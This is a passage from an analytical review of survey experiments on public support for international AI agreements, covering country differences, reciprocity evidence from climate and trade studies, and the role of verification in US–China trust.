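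Respondents' strongest preference was for broad participation, which leaves fewer countries free to ignore the rules. But they saw only the number of countries, from 40 to 160, not which countries would join. Some may have preferred the 160-country version because it would almost certainly include both the United States and China, while a 40-country version might not. For frontier AI, which countries join matters far more than how many. An agreement among 160 countries that left out China would cover less frontier development than a deal between the United States and China alone. Those two governments are now discussing such a deal, which would have far fewer members than any agreement in the experiment.

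Respondents across the six countries preferred the United Nations to write the proposal, although American and Chinese respondents could have picked their own governments. This fits Gallego and colleagues' earlier suspicion that people might see the United States and China as self-serving. No proposal in the experiment had two rival authors, so the experiment didn't measure what people think of a text that the two countries write jointly.

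An ordinary American poll gives some evidence that people like shared control. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 adults in March and April 2025 whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI systems. Among those who named an organisation, more than half chose a multinational partnership or a public-private partnership, even though most of the sample also thought it important for the United States to lead in AI. The combined figure overstates support for international management, because a public-private partnership need not involve another country. The most common single answer was "none of the above", which Sargent and colleagues interpret as having no opinion.

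In the poll, people who cared more about monitoring AI were more likely to want several countries involved. For each extra point out of ten they gave to the importance of monitoring, their odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" were about 23 per cent higher. The poll shows only a correlation, so concern about monitoring may not be the cause.

Stronger enforcement could have raised or lowered support in the conjoint experiment, because it makes an agreement more likely to work but also means giving up some national control. In the pooled results, people clearly preferred some enforcement mechanisms to none. But the text did not explain what enforcement would involve. An American who read "global enforcement" may have pictured a foreign company paying a fine, and probably did not picture a Chinese official stopping a training run in Texas, which the draft treaty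 by Scher and colleagues would allow. The result is good evidence that people dislike an agreement with no enforcement, but much weaker evidence that they would accept a particular method.

Agreements that focused on user data were the most popular, yet when the researchers asked people directly about their worries, autonomous weapons and job losses came up most. Gallego and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that people may think international rules would work better for privacy than for weapons or jobs. This seems plausible, as many people have seen privacy rules in operation. If so, a government cannot assume that people will support a treaty on a danger they fear, because they also have to believe the treaty would help.

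### Safety matters more than who makes the rules

Lundgren and Tallberg used simpler packages. Each proposal would strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". Either government authorities or technology firms would develop it, and it would apply at either the national or the international level. Respondents first read that each country would set national rules for itself, while many countries would agree on international rules. Each respondent then judged nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare.

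Averaged over the seven countries, a proposal was 12.5 percentage points more likely to win if it aimed at safety than if it aimed at innovation. The other two terms had much smaller effects. Government authority added 2.9 points compared with self-regulation by firms, as did international rules compared with national ones. Both estimates have a margin of error of just under 1 point, so the effects are probably real.

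The effects of the three terms can mostly be added together to compare whole proposals. A safety proposal with the less popular options for the other two terms (technology firms and national level) would win about 53 per cent of its contests, while an innovation proposal with the more popular options (government and international level) would win about 47 per cent. The stated aim therefore outweighs the other two terms combined. Lundgren and Tallberg found no sign that international rules help a safety proposal more than an innovation proposal.

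The ratings suggest limited enthusiasm for any of these packages. On the seven-point scale, 4 means "neither support nor oppose" and 5 means "somewhat support". The regression estimates put the most popular of the eight packages at about 4.8 and the least popular at about 4.5. Agreement with the general statement that AI requires regulation was higher, averaging 5.3 out of 7. The two questions are worded differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people support the principle more strongly than particular proposals.

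The smaller effects also depend on whether people answered a set of questions first, second or third. The order of the three subjects was random, so each preference should be about equally strong in all three sets if earlier questions didn't influence later ones. The preference for safety was about equally strong in all three. The preference for government authority averaged 2.9 points across the sets, but it was 4.0 points stronger in the second set than in the first, and 2.9 points stronger in the third than in the first. These figures imply that people had almost no preference for government in the first set (about half a point). The preference for international rules was 2.8 points stronger in the third set than in the first.

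Perhaps respondents focused on the proposals' aim at first and noticed the other terms only after several pairs. They may also have formed an opinion as they went. In either case, people who have given AI regulation little thought may hardly care who makes the rules or at what level, and their views on these terms could be easy to change.

The safety result is more solid, but the wording may have made safety an easy choice, because "people's safety" is a more obvious and direct benefit to respondents than "technological innovation". Lundgren and Tallberg tried to reduce this imbalance by describing the benefits and risks of AI before each set of pairs. But neither aim came with drawbacks, so respondents could choose safety without accepting a delay to a medical tool or job losses at an AI company. The 12.5 points therefore measure which aim people would put first, and a training cap intended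 to improve safety might be much less popular than safety itself.

### China and the United States

The averages hide large differences between countries. The table gives the effect of each term in percentage points. Brackets mark estimates that are not reliably different from zero.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 |
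| Germany | +21.0 | +5.7 | +4.2 |
| United States | +16.8 | +2.8 | (+0.4) |
| South Africa | +14.2 | (−3.0) | +7.0 |
| Brazil | +9.3 | −2.6 | +4.6 |
| India | (+3.0) | (+1.6) | +5.4 |
| China | (+1.3) | +10.5 | −4.0 |

China and the United States, the two countries that any frontier agreement most needs, were the only two in the study where people did not prefer international rules to national ones. Chinese respondents preferred national rules by 4 points. Americans showed no clear preference, and the sample was large enough to make an average effect of more than about 2 points unlikely. Lundgren and Tallberg think that people in leading AI countries may be less willing to share control because their countries have more to lose. That is a reasonable guess, but the study included only two such countries, so many other differences could explain the pattern.

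An average near zero could also come from two groups of Americans whose opposite preferences cancel out. Across the seven countries, people who would accept some loss of sovereignty to solve global problems clearly preferred international rules, while those who would not had almost no preference. The American sample was fairly evenly spread on that question.

Political caution is a less likely explanation for Chinese respondents' preference for national rules. Beijing promotes its own Global AI Governance Initiative, so respondents had no obvious need to reject international rules. Some may still have felt that national control was the loyal answer, and loyalty may also have influenced their strong preference for government over firms.

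These results are compatible with the finding by Gallego and colleagues that people in all six countries studied favoured UN leadership. Every proposal in that experiment was international, so someone who preferred national rules could still favour the UN over the other possible leaders.

Safety effects are small in both India and China, but the Indian result may partly reflect poor data quality. About 53 per cent of Indian respondents failed a demanding attention check, compared with 31 per cent in China, and careless answers pull effects towards zero. The Indian sample also had so few people with little education that the survey company gave some of them about 17 times the average weight, which made the estimates less precise. Neither problem is severe enough in China to explain the small effect there.

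A frontier agreement would need government authority, so the four packages with that term are the most relevant. The next table shows the percentage of contests each is predicted to win, calculated from the country estimates.

| Package with government authority | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, international | 60 | 54 |
| Safety, national | 60 | 58 |
| Innovation, international | 43 | 53 |
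| Innovation, national | 43 | 57 |

Respondents in both countries choose packages with international safety rules more often than the average package. Chinese respondents prefer national rules, but switching to international ones makes them only 4 points less likely to choose a package, compared with 10.5 points for handing authority to firms. This may be somewhat encouraging for negotiators, but respondents had to choose one of the packages, so the results don't show that either public would approve a treaty.

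The people who advise governments may have somewhat different priorities. Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 people who had none of these. The safety effect was 8.5 points smaller among the elite group, and the preference for government over firms was 8.6 points larger. The two groups did not clearly differ on international rules.

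Part of this gap may come from the mix of countries. About 48 per cent of Indian respondents and 35 per cent of Chinese respondents were in the high-income category, compared with about 13 per cent in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The elite group therefore probably contains many Indian and Chinese respondents, and Chinese respondents in particular had a weak preference for safety and a strong one for government. Comparing elites with other citizens within each country would better show whether the two groups disagree.

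### What people would prohibit

Ehret's experiment on domestic AI rules, conducted in 2019 before ChatGPT existed, came closer to including a cost. It asked people in Germany, the United Kingdom, Chile, India and China which algorithms they would prohibit. When an algorithm put the respondent and similar people at high risk of unemployment, rather than no risk, the chance of prohibition rose by 15 percentage points in Germany, 11 in the United Kingdom and Chile, and 7 in China. In India, a somewhat high risk raised it by 7 points.

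Some algorithms also created jobs, which made people 7 to 14 points less likely to prohibit them, depending on the country. Banning such an algorithm means losing the jobs, so this is perhaps the closest any of these AI experiments comes to measuring how the downsides of a restriction affect support for it. The effect was about as large in China (13 points) as in Germany (13) and the United Kingdom (14). If it carries over to frontier AI, support for limits could fall noticeably once people hear about the economic benefits they would give up. However, the samples averaged fewer than 200 people per country, and the experiment did not involve an international agreement.

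Responses to other concerns varied more between countries. Collecting data without consent raised the chance of prohibition by 22 points in Germany and 14 in the United Kingdom, but by only 8 or 9 in India and China, and it had no clear effect in Chile. Discrimination had clear effects in Germany, the United Kingdom and Chile but not in India or China. Because Ehret found more similar views across countries on jobs than on ethical standards, governments could find it easier to agree on protecting workers than on what counts as an unfair system. However, user data was the more popular subject in the experiment on international agreements.

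### What climate agreements add

A similar experiment on climate agreements did include a price. In *Mass Support for Global Climate Agreements Depends on Institutional Design* (2013), Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve showed people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States pairs of agreements. The agreements varied in their monthly cost to households, how countries would divide the costs, how many countries took part, those countries' share of global emissions, the penalty for missing targets, and who monitored compliance.

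Household cost had the largest effect, and cheaper agreements were more popular. People also preferred agreements that more countries joined, that divided costs according to familiar ideas of fairness, and that included a small penalty for countries that missed their targets.

People in the AI study by Gallego and colleagues also preferred broad participation and some enforcement, although the study concerned a very different problem and came more than ten years later. The enforcement results are only loosely comparable, because the climate experiment varied the size of a penalty, while the AI experiment varied who would do the enforcing. Neither result implies that stricter enforcement is always more popular.

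The case for broad participation also differs between climate and AI agreements. Nearly every country produces emissions, so each new member of a climate agreement can help reduce them. Frontier AI depends on a few companies and suppliers of advanced chips. Bechtel and Scheve separated the number of members from the share of emissions they produced, and an AI experiment could do the same by stating how much of the world's advanced computing power the members control. Respondents might then care less about the number of countries.

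International rules may also have had such a small effect in the study by Lundgren and Tallberg because the AI proposals had no stated cost. In climate policy, *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism* reports that joint action is an important driver of support, and suggests that it could make costly measures such as carbon pricing easier to accept. A country that cuts emissions alone pays the full cost of its cuts, while others share the benefit. Without a stated cost, respondents in the AI study had less reason to worry about their country paying alone. International rules might matter more if regulation were expensive, but the experiment did not test this.

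In their climate study, Bechtel and Scheve found that the terms had similar effects in all four countries. The British and German results in the AI table are also very close. But the climate study covered only rich Western democracies, and the AI results for China are a reason not to assume that the Chinese public would respond in the same way.

### What the AI experiments leave out

The first omission is a limit on frontier development itself. Gallego and colleagues tested proposals on subjects including autonomous weapons and general risk, but none would stop a company from training a more capable model. Lundgren and Tallberg's proposals concern how employers, police forces and armies use AI. Someone could want strict international rules on armed drones and still oppose a cap on training because it would also hold back research tools and ordinary consumer products. Someone else could want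 the cap because they fear losing control of AI, but have no strong views about AI in the workplace.

Neither study includes a cost to the respondent either, and some evidence suggests that costs affect public support on AI as well as on climate. In *Preferences over AI Regulation*, Gallego and Kuo presented people in the same six countries with arguments about the risks of AI, the costs of regulating it and the alternatives to government regulation. In most policy areas, the arguments about cost reduced support for regulation the most. These arguments were about regulation in general, so the results don't show how much a given price would reduce support for a treaty. Researchers registered another AI conjoint, *Justifying Privacy Intrusions through AI Policy Trade-offs*, in March 2026, but the trade-offs in its title concern privacy.

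Survey researchers would find it harder to put a price on a frontier AI agreement than on a climate agreement. Economists can at least estimate how much a carbon tax adds to a household's bills. The losses from a training cap would come mostly from products and medical advances that arrive later or never, and experts disagree widely about how large those losses would be. Researchers could still vary a plausible consequence, such as a two-year delay in new AI products or slower wage growth, as long as they treated the answers as reactions to that consequence and not as a forecast.

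Finally, neither experiment varies what a rival country gives up. Gallego and colleagues sometimes attributed a proposal to China, but they did not vary whether China accepted the same limits as everyone else. Lundgren and Tallberg did not name any partner. Some Americans may have chosen international rules because they imagined a treaty that bound China as tightly as the United States, while others may have rejected them because they imagined one that China would ignore. If both reactions were common, the average effect among Americans could be close to zero even though both groups would support a treaty that China kept.

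## How the other side's concessions change support

In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed the idea of pausing AI development, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress (2026), a Washington think tank. He assumes that American limits are worth having only if China accepts limits too. Voters who share that view would judge an AI agreement largely by what China concedes. Other voters might support or oppose American limits whatever China does.

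To find out how common each view is, researchers have to randomly vary the other country's concession. They have done this for tariffs, foreign investment and climate treaties, but apparently not yet for an AI agreement, in either published work or registered plans.

### Why a concession might matter

An agreement may work better when the rival makes concessions. If the danger from frontier AI comes from whichever company first builds a system that nobody can control, an American cap on training achieves little while Chinese companies continue training without one. People who reason this way could accept unequal terms, as long as the two countries' limits together removed the danger.

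Other people may care about fairness. In the ultimatum game, a laboratory experiment, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Players often reject low offers even though accepting would leave them better off. A voter with the same instinct might reject an AI treaty that favoured the other side, even if it would make their own country safer. Some people also dislike inequality in their own favour, so a treaty that required far more of China than of the United States might make some Americans uneasy too.

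A concession can also show what the rival intends. If China opened its data centres to inspectors before any treaty required it, Americans might conclude that it wanted an agreement to succeed. A concession is good evidence of this only if it requires giving up something valuable, because even a government that planned to cheat could make promises that required little sacrifice.

These motives should produce different reactions to a partial concession. Suppose that the United States stops all its largest training runs and China stops half of its. Someone who cares about results should prefer this to China stopping none, because it removes some of the danger. Someone who cares about fairness may see little difference, since the United States has given up more either way. Someone looking for signs of intent will want to know how much China lost by stopping.

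### Kinds of reciprocity

Reciprocity can be positive (answering cooperation with cooperation) or negative (answering refusal with refusal), and people may show one without the other. For example, a voter might turn against American limits if China refuses to cooperate, without supporting them any more strongly if China agrees.

Reactions can also spread beyond the country that caused them. Under direct reciprocity, a Chinese citizen who heard that the United States had rejected AI limits would become less willing to cooperate with it. Under generalised reciprocity, the same person would become less willing to cooperate with anyone, including European governments that had accepted the limits.

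### Reciprocity as an interaction

People are reciprocal only if their view of American limits depends on what China does. They can welcome a Chinese limit without being reciprocal, so a researcher has to compare four outcomes: limits by both countries, by only the United States, by only China, and by neither. In a hypothetical survey, 2,000 Americans each read about one of these outcomes and say whether they approve of it.

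| Percentage approving (invented data) | China sets no limits | China sets limits |
|---|---|---|
| United States sets no limits | 40 | 45 |
| United States sets limits | 35 | 60 |

American limits lower approval by 5 points when China has none (from 40 to 35) and raise it by 15 points when China has them (from 45 to 60). The interaction is the difference between these two effects:

I = (both − only them) − (only us − neither) = (60 − 45) − (35 − 40) = 20 points

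The difference is also 20 points when calculated for Chinese limits, which add 5 points when the United States has no limits and 25 when it has them.

If the four outcomes are equally common, the average effect of American limits (the AMCE) is +5 points, halfway between −5 and +15. A researcher who reported just the average would conclude that American limits are mildly popular and miss that these respondents oppose limiting their own country alone.

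Suppose instead that approval when both countries set limits is 40 per cent rather than 60. Chinese limits then add 5 points whether or not America sets its own, so respondents still like them. But American limits lower approval by 5 points whether or not China joins, so the interaction is zero. It would also be zero if American limits added 15 points in both cases, as they would among people who want their own country to act regardless of what China does.

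Interactions are harder to measure than average effects. With 500 people in each group, the margin of error for the interaction is about 8.8 points, twice the margin for the average effect. Halving the interaction's margin would take 8,000 respondents in total, so an experiment of ordinary size can easily miss modest reciprocity.

To separate positive from negative reciprocity, a study also needs a group that hears nothing about the rival. Suppose support for American limits is 60 per cent among people told that China accepted and 35 per cent among people told that it refused. The 25-point gap could come from either piece of news or from both. If support is 45 per cent among people who hear nothing, acceptance raises support by 15 points and refusal lowers it by 10.

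People who hear nothing about China's response will still assume one. Those who agree with Bessent already expect China to refuse, so news of a refusal should barely change their support, while an acceptance would surprise them. Those who take "treaty" to mean that everyone has signed should react more strongly to a refusal. Any finding that one kind of reciprocity affects support more than the other therefore depends partly on what people expected.

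### Climate treaties and other countries' emissions

A 2019 study used a design close to the one an AI experiment would need. Researchers asked American and Chinese adults and college students whether their country should sign an international climate treaty with commitments to cut greenhouse gases. They told some respondents that the other country would sign the same treaty, told some that it would not, and told some nothing about the other country.

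Average support fell in all four groups when people were told that the other country would refuse to sign. The effects were much less consistent when they were told it would agree. News that China would sign raised support among American adults but made no noticeable difference among American students. News that the United States would sign seemed to lower support in both Chinese groups, although that result could be due to chance.

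Fairness may explain the Chinese response. In 2012, greenhouse gas emissions per person were about 20 tons in the United States and 8 tons in China, so Chinese respondents may not have seen an American signature on the same treaty as an equal sacrifice. The researchers warned that securing large historical emitters first could put other countries off if negotiators neglected fairness. Some Chinese respondents may instead have felt that American cuts made their own less necessary.

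Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, found that public support was much less sensitive to other countries' refusal to act. They began with existing polls from 26 countries. In one, covering the United States and 12 European countries, an average of 79 per cent of people wanted to do as much as possible about climate change even if others did less, while 21 per cent wanted to do no more than others. In a World Bank poll of 16 countries, 73 per cent of American and 96 per cent of Chinese respondents favoured action whether or not other countries reached an agreement.

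Tingley and Tomz then asked 708 Americans what the United States should do in five situations, ranging from a large increase in most other countries' use of fossil fuels to a large decrease. They scored the answers from −100, for a large increase in American use, to 100, for a large decrease. The average was 53 when other countries kept their use the same. It rose to 64 when they made small cuts and to more than 70 when they made large ones. The average didn't fall when other countries increased their use.

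On average, respondents showed positive reciprocity but not negative reciprocity. After a small foreign increase, 7 per cent wanted the United States to conserve less, while 9 per cent wanted it to conserve more to compensate. In total, 55 per cent of respondents gave the same answer in all five situations, and 23 per cent consistently followed other countries in both directions.

The survey may understate how much people react to the other side's concessions. Each person answered for all five situations and could see what changed between them, so some may have kept to one answer to seem principled. The sample was also unusually liberal, with 53 per cent Democrats and 25 per cent Republicans, though the pattern was similar in both parties.

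The studies may also have found different reactions to refusal because they asked different questions. In the 2019 study, one named country refused to sign a treaty, and respondents said whether their own country should sign it anyway. Tingley and Tomz asked about most of the world rather than one country, and about emissions rather than a treaty. Americans also have reasons to burn less fuel whatever other countries do, such as cleaner air at home.

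People who don't want their country to pollute more in response to another country's pollution may still want to punish that country in other ways. In another experiment, Tingley and Tomz described a country that had said it would cut its fossil fuel use but then increased it sharply. Only 3 per cent of respondents wanted the United States to burn more in response, but 37 per cent wanted to cut off trade and 48 per cent wanted to criticise the country publicly. When the country had made the same promise in a signed treaty, support rose to 51 per cent for cutting off trade and 59 per cent for public criticism. The AI equivalent would be a voter who opposes lifting American safety limits after a Chinese violation but supports cutting off chip exports.

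They also tested whether other countries' behaviour matters more when action is expensive, as it should if people mainly fear paying alone. They reanalysed Bechtel and Scheve's climate experiment and found that people preferred broad agreements to narrow ones by roughly the same margin whatever the cost to their household. This is some evidence that stating a price for regulation in AI experiments would not make the preference for international rules much stronger.

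### Closed markets and foreign takeovers

Climate policy benefits everyone, while foreign investment is closer to a direct exchange in which each country decides whether to let the other's companies in. In *Reciprocity and Public Opposition to Foreign Direct Investment*, Chilton, Milner and Tingley (2017) described foreign companies trying to buy domestic ones and asked 2,010 Americans and 1,659 Chinese adults whether their government should block each purchase. They randomly varied several details, including how open the buyer's home country was to investment in the same industry.

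Opposition was 16 percentage points higher among Americans and 19 points higher among Chinese respondents when the buyer's home country banned such purchases entirely than when it had no restrictions. Partial restrictions raised opposition by 11 points among Americans and 8 among Chinese respondents. For Americans, a total ban raised opposition almost as much as a high risk to national security did (17 points), and more than learning that the buyer was Chinese instead of simply foreign (6 points).

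A treaty guaranteeing access reduced opposition by only 1 point in the United States and 5 in China. The comparison was with a country that already had no restrictions, so the treaty could add little, and the small reductions don't show that positive reciprocity is weak.

Chilton and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on recent changes in policy. They told the same respondents that a foreign country had made its companies harder or easier to buy, or had changed nothing, and asked how their own government should treat buyers from that country. Answers ran from 0 ("much easier") to 1 ("much harder").

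| Foreign country's recent change | Average American answer | Average Chinese answer |
|---|---|---|
| Much harder | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| No change | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Much easier | 0.60 | 0.48 |

A hostile change moved Americans' answers by 0.12, and a friendly one moved them by 0.05. For Chinese respondents, the figures were 0.13 and 0.08. The hostile change had the larger effect in both groups, even though answers had more room to move towards openness than towards restriction. Neither difference is statistically reliable on its own.

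In a third experiment, 838 Americans also learned how open the foreign country had been in the past and was now. Hostile behaviour had a larger effect than friendly behaviour in all four matched comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in two. In one comparison, answers moved by 0.09 when the country had always been more restrictive than the United States, and by 0.04 when it had always been more open by the same amount.

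These results support the view that people punish more readily than they reward, though Chilton and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show why. Respondents may have wanted to pressure the other country into opening up, or thought a one-sided arrangement unfair. They may also have used "do to them what they do to us" as a shortcut for answering a difficult question. Many people would find the details of an AI treaty at least as difficult, so they might use the same shortcut.

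### How American tariffs changed Chinese opinion

Steinberg and Tan (2022), in *Public responses to foreign protectionism*, examined how a real refusal to cooperate affected the Chinese public. They ran three online experiments between 2019 and 2021, each with about 3,000 respondents, who were younger and better educated than the population. Respondents said whether China should raise or lower its trade barriers, some after reading that the United States had raised its own.

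In April 2019, during a truce in the trade war, average support for open trade was 6.6 out of 10 among people who were not reminded of the American tariffs. The reminder lowered support by about two thirds of a point and raised the share who favoured higher barriers from 13 to 26 per cent. By the summer of 2019, after a sharp rise in American tariffs, support was about 2 points lower even without the reminder, which lowered it by a further 0.7. In 2021, under a new American president, the reminder lowered support by 0.9 points. Because most respondents probably already knew about the tariffs, the experiments may understate how much the tariffs themselves changed opinion.

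Similarly, in Steinberg and Tan's first two surveys, respondents who were reminded of American restrictions on high-technology products were much less likely to favour technology cooperation with foreign firms. Of their results, this is the closest to AI, and it suggests that American chip controls could reduce Chinese public support for an AI agreement. But the experiment concerned commercial cooperation, which people may value differently from cooperation to prevent a disaster.

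The reaction also seemed to extend beyond the United States. In the 2021 survey, Steinberg and Tan asked separately about trade with the United States and trade in general. The reminder lowered support for American trade by only 0.17 points. Each point of support for American trade went with 0.45 points of support for trade in general, so the desire to retaliate against the United States accounts for about 0.08 points (0.17 × 0.45), or around 9 per cent of the total fall of 0.90.

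Steinberg and Tan interpret the remainder as a sign of generalised reciprocity. That is plausible, but it includes every other way the reminder could have worked. For instance, a person might conclude that depending on foreign markets is risky, without resenting anyone. Support for American trade was also low to begin with, at 2.6 out of 10, so much of the desire to retaliate may have predated the survey. Steinberg and Tan calculate that asking the questions in the opposite order might have raised the share explained by direct retaliation, but probably to less than 40 per cent.

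In the second survey, support for open trade was 0.4 points higher when people given the reminder were also told that retaliatory tariffs would break World Trade Organization rules. An existing AI agreement might similarly discourage people from demanding immediate retaliation.

These experiments are strong evidence of negative reciprocity in China, but none of them told people that the United States had lowered its barriers, so they can't show whether an American concession would have restored the lost support.

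### Matching and partial concessions

Quek and Yeung (2026), in *Deescalating a Trade War*, directly tested the effect of concessions. In April and May 2023, they asked 1,913 Americans and 1,601 Chinese citizens to imagine a trade war between the two countries in 2025. One country removed tariffs on $100 billion of the other's goods. In response, the other removed tariffs on $150 billion, $100 billion or $50 billion of goods, or removed none. Respondents then said whether they approved of how their own country had handled the situation.

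The table shows the percentage who approved. A few entries are calculated from differences that Quek and Yeung report.

| Who moved first, and who was asked | No reply | $50 billion | $100 billion | $150 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States first, Americans asked | 60 | 63 | 79 | 77 |
| China first, Chinese asked | 63 | 67 | 76 | 76 |
| China first, Americans asked | 45 | 69 | 72 | 67 |
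| United States first, Chinese asked | 70 | 84 | 77 | 79 |

When their own country had moved first, people wanted the rival to match it. A full match from China raised American approval by 19 points compared with no reply, while a half-sized reply raised it by only 3 points, which could be due to chance. Chinese respondents reacted similarly, with increases of 13 and 4 points. A reply larger than the original offer did not raise approval further in either country.

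People were less demanding of their own side. Americans approved about equally of replying with $50 billion, $100 billion or $150 billion, and much less of not replying. In China, not replying was also the least popular choice, though by smaller margins.

This pattern is hard to explain by economic benefits alone. A half-sized reply still lowers tariffs on $50 billion of exports, so people judging only by the benefits should have liked it noticeably better than no reply. The pattern fits better with people feeling that the rival had taken advantage of them. Americans also approved less when their own country failed to reply to China (45 per cent) than when China failed to reply to them (60 per cent), although the first outcome left the United States $100 billion ahead. Fear of retaliation is a less likely explanation, because respondents who were comfortable with risk reacted no differently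 from the rest.

In an earlier experiment that Quek and Yeung describe, Ryan Brutger and Brian Rathbun varied how deeply the United States and an unnamed partner would each cut tariffs under a trade agreement. Americans thought equal cuts were fairest, but they were just as supportive of an agreement that favoured the United States. Support was lowest when the United States made deeper cuts than its partner. Voters may therefore value fairness mainly because it protects their country from a bad deal.

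The trade-war experiment didn't measure approval when neither country made a concession, which is one of the four figures needed to calculate an interaction. If N is that missing percentage, the interaction for Americans is 79 − 45 − 60 + N, or N − 26, using the 79 per cent approval when the United States moved first and China matched it. Using the 72 per cent approval when China moved first, it is N − 33. American opinion was therefore reciprocal in the strict sense if more than about a third of Americans would have approved of continuing the trade war unchanged, which seems likely but isn't certain. For Chinese respondents, N would have to exceed about 57 per cent.

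The experiment also tested only one partial reply. People might treat $90 billion as a match for $100 billion, and nobody knows the smallest amount between $50 billion and $100 billion that they would count as a match.

### Does refusal hurt more than a concession helps?

The other side's concessions probably do change support when two countries are exchanging concessions. The investment experiments suggest this, as does the 2019 climate treaty study, in which a refusal by the other side lowered support in every group. Tingley and Tomz found the opposite, but their respondents were reacting to global emissions in general and had reasons to cut fuel use anyway. The trade-war experiment doesn't settle the question because every group was told something about the rival's response.

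An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing would look more like an exchange, so a Chinese refusal could considerably reduce public support. But when American officials regularly say that China won't stop, ordinary polls may already reflect much of that loss. A credible Chinese acceptance might then raise support by more than another refusal would lower it. This is a guess about people's expectations, and an experiment could test it by first asking them what they think China will do.

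*Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) reports three experiments in ten countries with large carbon emissions. Unconditional pledges to act raised support for ambitious policy in other countries, but pledges conditional on others doing the same did not, perhaps because they don't commit a government to anything until others act. This is a problem for negotiators, who attach conditions so that other countries can't exploit them. Conditional pledges did seem more useful for winning support at home.

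Public support also depends on how the other side's cooperation changes over time. A survey experiment with 2,324 respondents described a hypothetical easing of tensions between the United States and China in the South China Sea. Americans were less supportive when Chinese cooperation was erratic or declining than when it was steady or growing. A large first concession followed by smaller ones could therefore be worse for public support than modest concessions that grow.

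The rival's identity probably changes the size of all these effects. Nicoli, Burgoon and Cali surveyed people in seven countries in April 2025 for *Threat perception, reciprocity, and Foreign-Policy preferences*. In their preliminary results, support for punitive measures rose when another country imposed restrictions, but it depended heavily on whether respondents already saw that country as a friend or an enemy. Similarly, in an experiment by Schweinberger and Sattler that Quek and Yeung also describe, people in the United States, Australia and Germany were less willing to reward a tariff cut when it came from an adversary. In August 2018, Quek and Yeung found that Americans' support for lifting import limits fell by 0.71 on a seven-point scale if China would gain more than the United States, and by 0.29 if an unnamed country would.

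### What carries over to AI

The registered AI experiments closest to this question vary things other than the other side's concessions. For example, in *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences*, Betai and Chen (2025) give people short texts about the effects of AI.

Two American polls suggest that many people want limits on AI whatever China does. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz (2026) reports that most of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter regulation even when told that the United States might lose its lead as a result. In an older poll by America's New Majority Project, the share who wanted AI developed as quickly as possible rose from 19 to 33 per cent after respondents considered the threat of Chinese dominance, but 50 per cent still preferred limits. Neither poll tested how a Chinese concession would change support,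 and both were about American policy, not a treaty.

The finding most likely to apply to AI agreements is that a rival's refusal to reciprocate lowers support without eliminating it. Even in the trade-war experiment, 60 per cent of Americans approved of an American concession that China didn't return. It also seems reasonable to expect that voters will compare what each side gives up, and that a Chinese concession that looks half as large as the American one will add much less than half as much support as an equal concession would.

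But AI differs from climate in how much one country can achieve alone. An American cut in emissions slows warming a little whatever China does, but an American halt on frontier AI might only delay a dangerous system until a Chinese company built it. China's participation could therefore matter far more to people who fear losing control of AI. People who worry about job losses or privacy at home have less reason to wait for China. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who see AI as riskier prioritize safety over innovation more strongly, but this doesn't show whether they would accept limits on their own country alone.

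AI limits are harder to reverse than tariff cuts. A government can restore a tariff within weeks if the other side gives nothing in return, but a company that stops training for a year may not catch up. Support for an American pause that China didn't join may therefore be lower than the 60 per cent approval for an unreciprocated tariff cut.

Concessions on AI are also harder to compare. Everyone can see that $50 billion is half of $100 billion, but few people could say whether Chinese inspections of data centres match an American cap on training. Even identical caps would be more restrictive for the country whose companies were planning larger training runs. Politicians could therefore present the same treaty as balanced or as a surrender, and Brutger and Rathbun's results suggest that calling it a surrender would reduce public support.

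People's beliefs about China's AI abilities will also affect how much they value its concessions. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of an older survey report, found that Americans underestimated both countries' standing in AI research and development. Someone who thinks China is far behind has little reason to give up anything for a Chinese limit. Opinions may have changed since then, and a new experiment could tell some respondents how close the two countries are. People may also doubt that China would keep its promises, and then even a generous offer would add little support.

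An experiment on AI could combine the best features of these studies. It would vary American and Chinese limits independently, setting each to none, partial or full, and describe what happens if neither country acts. Another group would read only about the American limits, so that researchers could measure the effects of acceptance and refusal separately. Running the experiment in China could be difficult, because Chilton and colleagues couldn't get legal approval there for questions that highlighted national security or rivalries with other countries. But Quek and Yeung's later survey shows that researchers can ask Chinese citizens about concessions between the two governments, if they ask whether people approve of the country's handling of the situation and don't mention its leaders.

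## Trust in the rival and the demand for verification

A Chinese promise to cap AI training matters to American voters only if they expect China to keep it. If China signs a treaty and then trains large models in secret, the United States may end up worse off than with no treaty, because its own companies will have stopped. Verification, the means by which parties check each other's compliance, could ease this fear. But China is unlikely to admit inspectors to its data centres unless the United States does the same, so verification may also reduce public support.

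A simple calculation shows how much trust a voter needs. Suppose an American scores possible outcomes from 0 to 100. A treaty that China keeps scores K, a treaty that China secretly breaks scores C, and no treaty scores N. If the voter thinks China will keep its word with probability q, the treaty looks better than nothing when

qK + (1 − q)C > N, or q > (N − C) ÷ (K − C)

With invented scores of K = 80, C = 10 and N = 40, q has to be above 30 ÷ 70, or about 0.43. If inspections would expose cheating within weeks, American companies could resume training before they fell far behind. A broken treaty might then score 30 instead of 10, and q would only have to be above 10 ÷ 50, or 0.2. Inspections can also raise q, because a government that expects to get caught has less reason to cheat.

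Few voters reason this formally, but the calculation shows why someone who thinks China will probably cheat can still sensibly favour a treaty if the cheating would be detected early or if the alternative is frightening enough.

### How far the two publics trust each other

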